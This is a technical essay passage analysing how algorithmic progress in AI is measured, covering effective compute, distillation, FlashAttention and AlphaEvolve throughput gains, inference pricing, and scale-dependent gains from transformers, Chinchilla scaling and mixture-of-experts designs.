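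Distillation can still contribute to a frontier model when combined with other training methods. In its essay, Epoch AI says there is some chance that OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly on GPT-4.5's outputs. If so, distillation presumably saved compute early in o3's training, and other kinds of training then improved the model further. The gain at the frontier would depend on those other methods and on how much compute distillation left for them.

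### Limits upwards and limits downwards

The opposite mismatch appears in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a forecast by the research organisation Forethought. The forecast starts from an AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers, and estimates that the system's training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before software reaches a final limit.

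The estimate has two parts. The first compares AI training with human learning. Forethought assumes that training the system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP of learning over 30 years. If the system and the brain have similar abilities, training is about four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six. The second part estimates how far software could exceed the brain's efficiency. Forethought multiplies several guesses: a factor of 10 to 100,000 because a human lifetime provides too little data for a brain of that size, 3 to 300 for better data, 3 to 100 for escaping the brain's physical constraints, and several smaller factors. The product is 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some of the factors may overlap.

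They specify that these are limits "upwards", meaning more capability from fixed training compute. They say limits "downwards", meaning less training compute for fixed capability, could be much smaller. Nobody, they argue, could train human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses in a single forward pass (one run through the network to produce one token).

The arithmetic supports them. If software improved by 16 orders of magnitude and the compute needed to train the original system fell by the same factor, someone could train that system, which could replace every researcher at an AI company, with 10¹² FLOP. The 1.5-billion-parameter model described earlier would use more than that to write a thousand-token answer. Even at the midpoint of the range, 11 orders of magnitude, training would take 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a thousandth of what it takes to train that small model.

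If capability = g(A · C), the two limits must be identical, because A is the same number in both directions. Forethought separates them and so accepts that the formula fails at the extremes, although its own simulation tracks software as one quantity with one ceiling. That is defensible in the simulation because the developer has a fixed stock of chips and wants the best system it can get from them, so only the upward limit matters. The simulation would be a bad guide to how little compute someone else would need to train the first system again.

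The two kinds of limit also need different evidence. Researchers can measure downward savings by retraining an old model. Forethought notes that training efficiency for matching GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Cunningham and colleagues' later figure, a 700-fold saving, is still just under three orders of magnitude. Nobody can measure the upward limit this way, because it concerns systems that do not exist. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an author said the figures came from asking various people for their guesses, and agreed that the range should be much wider.

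Compute savings can therefore overstate the improvement available at the frontier, as they do with distillation, or understate it, as they would if Forethought is right about the distance to the limits. No general correction converts the savings into a measure of that improvement.

### One gain with two uses

Someone who thinks efficiency and capability are one quantity can accept most of this and still argue that the critics are confusing a gain with its uses. On this view, a developer can use the same gain either to reach a given capability with less compute or to reach a higher capability with the same compute.

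Pilz and colleagues' main illustration fits this description well. A large investor is the first to train a model with "Capability X", followed by a company with a moderate budget and finally an individual. Each one's spending stays constant, and all three can use the same improvements. The access effect and the performance effect describe what one series of improvements does for people with different budgets.

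If the gain is one quantity, the rate at which smaller groups catch up with a leading laboratory should equal the rate at which the laboratory's own effective compute grows at constant spending, which researchers could check. A university group with a thousandth of the laboratory's budget needs a thousandfold gain to reach what the laboratory can do today, which takes a little over six years at 3× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median rate of 16× a year, which shortens the lag to two and a half years. Distillation accounts for some of that speed but does not help the laboratory, so the lag can shrink without the laboratory's progress speeding up. The two rates cover different years and different kinds of training, so the difference between them does not measure distillation alone.

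Secrecy has the reverse effect. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A method that stays inside one laboratory advances the frontier but gives outsiders no access. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the method is still worth the same multiple of compute to anyone who has it. But fast frontier progress does not show that old capabilities are getting cheaper for everybody at the same rate.

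Those who treat efficiency and capability as one quantity also have a decent answer on performance ceilings, which is that an efficiency gain still has uses when it can no longer raise a model's performance. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors near a ceiling could keep an advantage in defence by running more copies of a model or running them faster.

Distillation is harder to accommodate. A defender of the equivalence can charge the teacher's compute to the student, which removes most of the efficiency gain, or leave distilled models out of the data, as the *Rosetta Stone* paper does when it estimates frontier progress. Either choice protects the equivalence by narrowing what counts as an efficiency gain. A developer that serves customers with a distilled model still needs less compute, as does a newcomer that distills someone else's model without paying to train the teacher.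 Those savings can raise frontier capability indirectly if the developer moves the freed chips to its next large training run, but that increase comes from a higher C, with A unchanged.

The defence works best for small changes close to the budgets where they were measured. For one doubling of efficiency, the two methods need to differ by a constant factor only over a narrow stretch of the curve, and the old method needs to be capable of only slightly better performance than it has already reached. A frontier laboratory with spare data and a task that still has room for improvement can treat a saving in compute and an improvement in capability as interchangeable with little error. Over 16 orders of magnitude, the same assumption implies that one could train a human-level researcher with the compute for a few hundred tokens of text.

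Forecasters trade the two uses against each other in practice. In a variant of its model, Forethought supposes that accelerating progress makes retraining a bottleneck, so developers use part of their software gains to shorten training runs. In the central case, software doubles about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The variant adds a sixth doubling, which is used to halve the length of training, and the forecasts hardly change. But Forethought's model counts software as having doubled when the improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI, while shortening a training run depends on how fast the developer can train. The trade therefore assumes that gains in running an AI convert into gains in training it at a fixed rate.

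## Faster code, cheaper training and cheaper running

Whether gains in running an AI and gains in training it convert at a fixed rate depends on what makes up a developer's computing bill. Throughput is the number of operations per second that the developer gets from a chip. The developer also needs a certain number of operations to train a model to a given level, and a certain number to run it on a task. They combine like this:

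chip time for training = training operations / operations per second

chip time per task = (operations per token × tokens per task) / operations per second

Multiplying either by the price of chip time gives a cost in dollars. Improving any of these terms saves money, so the cost alone doesn't show which one changed. A FLOP count covers only the numerator of each fraction, so it misses improvements in the denominator.

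### More arithmetic in less time

The standard example of a throughput gain concerns attention, the step in which a transformer compares every token in a text with every other. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. The usual code writes the whole table of comparisons to the chip's main memory and reads it back for the next step. The chips used for the tests in *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) have a main memory that moves at most 2 terabytes a second and a small memory next to the processors that moves about 19. The processors therefore spend most of the attention step waiting for data.

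FlashAttention cuts the table into blocks that fit in the fast memory and completes the work on each block there. Attention has to turn each row of comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and each proportion depends on the whole row. FlashAttention keeps a running total for each row and rescales the earlier results as new blocks arrive, so the answer is exact. Training needs the table again to work out how to adjust the parameters, and FlashAttention recomputes it instead of fetching it from main memory.

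The repeated computation adds arithmetic, as Dao and colleagues' measurements on a medium-sized GPT-2 show:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention uses 13% more floating-point operations (FLOP) than the code it replaced but runs 5.7 times as fast, because the chip performs about 6.5 times as many operations per second. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, gives a more typical speed-up of two to three times and notes that the number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length.

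FLOP counts can also overstate how much time a method saves. Earlier methods approximated attention to speed it up, which takes far less arithmetic on long texts, but Dao and colleagues point out that many of them save no time in practice. On a set of long-text tests, one of these methods, Reformer, ran 1.3 times as fast as a standard transformer and scored slightly lower, while FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy.

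Attention is only part of a training run, so the gain for a whole run is smaller. A throughput multiplier depends on the code used for comparison, just as a compute-equivalent gain depends on the reference method. Dao and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 in 2.7 days, which was 3.5 times as fast as with a popular library from Hugging Face (9.5 days) and 1.7 times as fast as with the more heavily optimised Megatron-LM (4.7 days). For BERT, the gain was 15% over the code with which Nvidia had set a speed record.

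Faster code can still lead to a better model. Dao and colleagues used some of the saved time to train GPT-2 on passages four times as long. Training took 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM with short passages, and the loss fell from about 2.90 to 2.86. Under the scaling exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, getting the same improvement from scale alone would take about 1.3 times as much training compute. FlashAttention also needs much less memory. Earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing on Path-X, a test in which the model must tell whether a path connects two points in an image. A transformer with FlashAttention got 61.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

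Throughput gains can be counted in either factor of the product A · C. If C is measured in FLOP, faster code gets more FLOP out of the same chips, so C rises and A stays the same. If C is measured in chip-hours, A rises instead. Both conventions work, but mixing them causes errors. A forecaster who estimates the growth of A from falling prices and the growth of C from the FLOP of actual training runs counts the gain from faster code twice, because both measures reflect it. Estimating A from FLOP-based studies and C from the number of chips a laboratory owns leaves the gain out.

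### A 23% faster kernel

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel for this operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Cutting training time by 1% lets the same chips do 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as much training in the original time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP becomes one of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, this lowers the loss by about 0.05%. Software that improves 3× a year makes the same gain in a little over three days.

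A 23% gain shrinks to 1% because the kernel takes up a small part of the run. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law. Setting k to 1.23 and the overall speed-up to 1.01 gives a share of about 5%, so training would have sped up by less than 6% even if the kernel had taken no time. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov describes the 23% as an improvement in the kernel's practical running time. If he means that the time fell by 23%, the kernel's share was closer to 4%.

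Google DeepMind lists two other savings that are easy to convert incorrectly into effective compute. A scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, which would be a multiplier of about 1.007 if it applied evenly to AI training. AlphaEvolve also made a version of the FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but converting this into effective compute requires knowing how much of a training run that kernel takes up. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of experts' time to days of automated experiments. This saving in research labour may matter more than the 1% in the long run, but it isn't a multiple of training compute.

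### A 52-fold speed-up without a twofold acceleration

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports much larger gains. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

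Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rates the model's AI research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. But it reports that, by the company's own measures, AI has not doubled the pace of development for any sustained period.

These findings are compatible, partly because the starting code leaves so much room for improvement. If Claude made the chip work faster without changing how much arithmetic the program did, a 52-fold gain means the original code used less than 2% of what the chip could deliver. A frontier laboratory's training code has much less room for improvement, so it is much closer to the limit on kernel gains that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Anthropic warns against reading the 52× as a real-world training speed-up and treats the comparison between models on the same task as the informative part.

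The 52× figure is a speedup of one program, while a twofold acceleration would mean the whole company makes progress twice as fast. If software improves at 3× a year, twice the pace would mean 9× a year. A single 52-fold gain in throughput, even if it applied to a real training run, would raise effective compute once and would not change the later rate of improvement unless the extra compute also sped up research.

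Amdahl's law applies to research as well. Doing work of this kind 52 times as fast doubles the overall pace of developing a model only if that work originally took up at least 51% of the time. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Its staff also have many more ideas than they can pursue. In a survey of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a fourfold gain in personal output would not make the company four times as fast if the work then had to wait for review or for chips.

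A more recent figure can be misread in the same way. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a share of the work, not a rate of progress. If that work used to take 26% of the time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before, the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

The system card's finding does not rule out acceleration, since a pace 1.8 times as fast would also be consistent with it. The finding rests mainly on Anthropic's own measures, although the company says outside testing agreed with them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a public contest in fast model training. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

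### What users pay

The price of running a model reflects almost everything at once, including throughput, which makes it a useful check on FLOP counts but hard to interpret. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. This gave them the cost of running a whole benchmark, which they fitted with

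log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε

where t is the date, ε is an error term and the logit stretches out scores close to 0 and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price falls for a constant score. Among models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared, it fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year.

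Gundlach and colleagues then try to separate technical progress from other causes of falling prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. The price of a given score fell more slowly among these models, and they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins on other models. They also divide by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware. On the science test, the factor of 5.3 splits into about 1.15 for competition, 1.43 for hardware and 3.2 for algorithms. On the mathematics test, competition accounts for a factor of 2.5 and algorithms for 3.3.

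The resulting 3× a year is similar to the usual figure for training, but it measures something else, and the similarity makes it look more secure than it is. It is based only on the models with the best combination of price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model, the factor left for algorithms on the science test is 0.85, with a 90% interval of 0.43 to 1.70, which is consistent with no progress. They explain that many developers were optimising for things these benchmarks don't measure, such as speed of response. That is plausible, and it means that 3× describes the best available models rather than the typical one.

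Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues define algorithmic progress in inference as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but a price can't separate that reduction from other savings. In an earlier post, they acknowledge that their estimate includes innovations that don't reduce the number of operations, such as better scheduling and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely). They also divide the savings into two groups. Some methods reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token, such as distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network at a time. Others reduce the cost of using each parameter. Methods in the second group would all contribute to the 3× figure even if the number of operations never changed.

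Prices per token can mislead too, because newer models may use more or fewer tokens for the same job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 needed nearly nine times fewer tokens, but its price per token was higher, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to roughly fivefold a year.

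In two recent releases, the claimed cost of a task also fell by more than the price per token. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports a price per token 20% lower than for Opus 5, while Anthropic claims that typical workloads cost about 40% less because the model also uses fewer tokens. If every price had fallen by 20%, a 40% saving would imply 25% fewer tokens. But the price of rereading stored text fell by 60%, which may account for part of the saving. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic keeps the price per token the same as for Sonnet 5 and claims a cost per task up to 30% lower. These figures come from the seller, and since the new models are also more capable, they don't measure the price of a constant level of capability.

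### Trading training compute for inference compute

Two models with the same effective training compute can cost different amounts to run. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule that a model's parameters grow roughly with the square root of its training compute. The rule describes "compute-optimal" models, for which the developer chooses the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for a training budget. With a hundred times the compute, such a model has about ten times the parameters, trains on about ten times the data, and costs about ten times as much to run per token.

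Now consider three ways for the laboratory in the earlier example to get from a loss of 2.00 to 1.93. Each doubles its effective compute. The laboratory can double physical compute, find a method that makes every training token count twice, or find one that makes every parameter count twice. Applying the square-root rule to effective parameters and effective data gives the following results, with the original model's size and running cost set to 1:

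| Route to a loss of 1.93 | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Running cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the physical compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Each training token counts twice | 10²⁵ | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Each parameter counts twice | 10²⁵ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All three models have an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the same loss, but the first two cost twice as much to run as the third. A single multiplier on training compute leaves out this difference.

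Developers who expect heavy use can also deliberately train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. Reaching the same performance then takes more training compute, but generating each token takes less. If efficiency is measured only by training FLOP, this choice looks like a decline in software efficiency.

Reasoning models allow a trade in the other direction, since a model can do better by writing more before it answers. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the trade-off from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. As Epoch AI recounts his argument, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the score rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning, Ord concludes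 that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI agrees that inference is often the cheaper way to improve but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, the charts have few points, and a better learning algorithm can more than double the slope.

Ho and Berg (2025) value the step to reasoning models differently, as equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute. This compute-equivalent gain leaves out the cost of running the models, which can differ. By the square-root rule, a model with ten times the pre-training compute would cost about 3.2 times as much per token as the original model. A reasoning model built from the original costs the same per token as the original but writes more tokens. If it writes more than about 3.2 times as many tokens as the larger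 model, it costs more per answer, even though it saves training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. They associate roughly half of the measured progress on the science test with higher spending on inference.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cautions that a higher inference cost does not necessarily mean that progress comes from inference scaling. An AI system will use more tokens on a job ten times as long, but a person would also need more hours, so the system's cost relative to human labour may not change. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though it illustrates the point with invented data. This explanation works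 less well for the costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because their benchmark questions stayed the same. A person would take no longer to answer them in 2025 than in 2024, so a higher cost per run means more spending relative to human labour. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise in those benchmark scores to better software will overestimate both A and the number of copies of the best system that a laboratory can afford to run.

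## Algorithms whose advantage depends on scale

A training method that halves the compute needed for a small run may save nine-tenths of the compute needed for a large one, or none of it. Effective compute is the product of two separate numbers, software quality A and physical compute C, only if a method saves the same proportion at every scale. That depends on how steeply loss falls as compute increases, with the method and without it.

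### When the slopes differ

Set aside the irreducible loss. Suppose that what remains, the reducible loss, follows a power law for both methods: a · C^(−α) for the old one and a′ · C^(−α′) for the new one. The exponents determine how steeply each curve falls. To find the compute-equivalent gain f, set the new method's loss at C/f equal to the old method's loss at C:

a′ · (C / f)^(−α′) = a · C^(−α)

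Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a / a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and f is a constant. Otherwise f changes with C, and even a small difference between the exponents has a large effect over a wide range of compute. With α = 0.05 and α′ = 0.06, f grows about 1.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, and tenfold for every millionfold increase.

### From LSTMs to transformers

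*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looks for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that revert one part of a system to an older version and measure the efficiency lost. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

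Each change gave less than a twofold gain. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, gave a factor of 1.87. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, from the older SGD to AdamW gave 1.67, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44. A newer activation function gave 1.17, and the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

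The gains also combine to less than their product. Multiplying the separate gains from four components predicts that changing all four back at once would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. Before the transformer, the leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that an old part performs worse inside a new design than among the parts it was built for, so testing parts one at a time overstates each part's contribution.

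They then added rough estimates from other studies for better data (3×), mixture-of-experts designs (2×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). That brought the total to about 76×, still too small by a factor of 290.

To find the rest, they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted power laws to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An early-style transformer, with the four components changed back, had an exponent of 0.089, so its curve is nearly parallel to the modern one's. Changing the optimiser hardly affected the exponent either.

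Putting the published constants into the formula for f gives the following gains:

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The paper's own values, 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5, are slightly higher than those calculated from its published exponents, presumably because the exponents are rounded.

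### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute (C) on the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their model Chinchilla.

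Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it, by taking Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula as correct and working out how much compute the older rule wastes. The gain is about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The two rules agree near the scales that Kaplan and colleagues studied and then diverge, so the gain depends on scale but is not a simple change of exponent. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule until 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether many did.

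Extrapolated to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that the paper takes as the compute level of 2023, the pieces multiply as follows:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

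The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. On this measure, two changes account for 88% of the total. The 3,360-fold gain over 2012–2023 equals 2.1× a year and is still a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000. The paper suggests that data selection, tokenizers, many minor innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

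These figures come from the latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier version, for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, had a total of 6,930×. The total has since halved, which is a fair indication of how sensitive the extrapolation is, though the share of progress that depends on scale stayed close to 90%.

The paper estimates that the total gain from algorithms at 10¹⁶ FLOP is about 20×. Moore's law would have given 32× in a decade, so someone training very small models may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

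### Progress with nothing new

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which the field switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of its training runs. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Even though nobody improved an algorithm over those seven years, a statistical estimate like Ho and colleagues' would show tenfold algorithmic progress, or about 39% a year.

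Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues use their fitted curves to work through a similar case, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It does not grow relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because every model in the series has the same 2× advantage over them.

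The growth rate therefore also depends on the reference method, and can be anywhere from zero to 63% a year. A forecaster who measures 63% a year against LSTMs and extends the trend is assuming that compute will keep growing 4.1-fold a year, because this part of the trend would stop if compute stopped growing.

One can still define effective compute against an old reference method. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, allows for a steeper exponent by multiplying a growth rate in its model by a constant. In the LSTM comparison, the transformer's effective compute grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, so every tenfold increase in physical compute multiplies effective compute by about 24. This definition is consistent, but effective compute no longer splits into a software part and a hardware part.

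Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) tries to separate the two by holding compute constant. Using an earlier version of the paper, which had larger totals, it compares the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 as compute actually grew (21,400×) with the gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP (155×). Efficiency doubles about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with constant compute. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers. Forecasts of what research could achieve on fixed hardware, or of how long a cap on training compute would remain effective, should not start from the 7-month rate.

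The slower rate may not be the right one for such a forecast either. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, C) · C

Suppose compute is 10 units. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more until compute grows too. If every algorithm worked like this, research on fixed hardware would soon stop raising capability. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for different ones. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period.

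### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) had already divided innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. It puts the transformer in the first group, with a gain of 20 to 50×. This range comes from published machine translation results, such as the base transformer using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match or beat a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99% of all gains so far.

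Their own experiments give this classification only weak support. They trained a small version of GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps and compared the compute needed to reach a given loss with and without each change:

| Change | Expected type | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
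| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods, which simplify the attention step, improve with size. But Sanderson and colleagues report that both finished the larger run with a lower minimum loss than the baseline. By their definition, the gain should be at least 1, so the reported gains of 0.93 and 0.96 don't fit the paper's other numbers. The compute-independent bundle lost about half its advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend is real, the advantage of these methods also depends on scale, but it shrinks as models grow.

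They did not test mixture-of-experts models, but they class the technique as compute-dependent and estimate a gain of 7 to 11×. The lower figure comes from a published comparison between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with the same number of operations per token. The higher figure comes from the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that also differ in many other ways. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reviewed several earlier studies and instead treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as at most 2× and the same at every scale.

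Larger experiments support scale dependence. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows as a power of training compute, and predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. To test this, they trained one such model and a dense one on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used 0.85 billion parameters per token and reached a slightly lower loss than the dense model, which had 6.1 billion. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that it grows comes from runs between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

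Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the gap widens with model size and budget. Forethought takes a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP from that paper, several times what Tian and colleagues' formula gives at the same scale. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which accounts for chip memory, gives an example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, a gain of only 1.7×. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and does not change the exponent.

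Some of this disagreement is about what counts as one method. Developers have learned to use many more experts and make each one smaller, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues say these improvements fall outside the period they studied. A constant 2× could be about right for the older designs but much too low for the newer ones. Counting only FLOP also favours mixture-of-experts models, because it ignores how much memory they need. Tian and colleagues trained one with 17.5 billion parameters in total, nearly three times as many as the dense model it beat.

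Under Tian and colleagues' fitted formula, the advantage of their design grows by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows by about 15% a year. The series of models with zero growth against dense transformers would then show growth, again without any new discovery.

### Small experiments and old baselines

The largest LSTM in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, calls an extrapolation of that length heroic and notes that scale dependence might itself depend on scale. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360×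 to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total throughout that range, so their share is much better supported than the total.

The gap between the exponents also depends on how well the LSTMs were trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues searched for good learning rates for each design at 11 sizes, and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their single-layer one. They admit that settings they did not try could narrow the gap or change its slope. In a similar case, recent work found settings that let SGD train transformers nearly as well as Adam, after researchers had long thought SGD much worse.

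The comparison also depends on the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers do, but fall behind on later ones. The new experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which favours the LSTM. But the LSTM was trained with gradients propagated back through only 32 tokens at a time, which probably hurt it.

Other recurrent networks, which also read one token at a time, show that a new design need not change the slope. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared LSTMs with another recurrent design and found almost the same exponent, about 0.066, as data increased. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a modern redesign of the LSTM and found an exponent of 0.047, compared with 0.050 for a transformer trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Over five orders of magnitude, that difference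 would only double the transformer's advantage, whereas the older LSTM's exponent would increase it 25-fold. This suggests that the shallow slope came from the LSTMs of that time and not from reading text in sequence. The historical comparison still holds, since nobody had an xLSTM in 2017.

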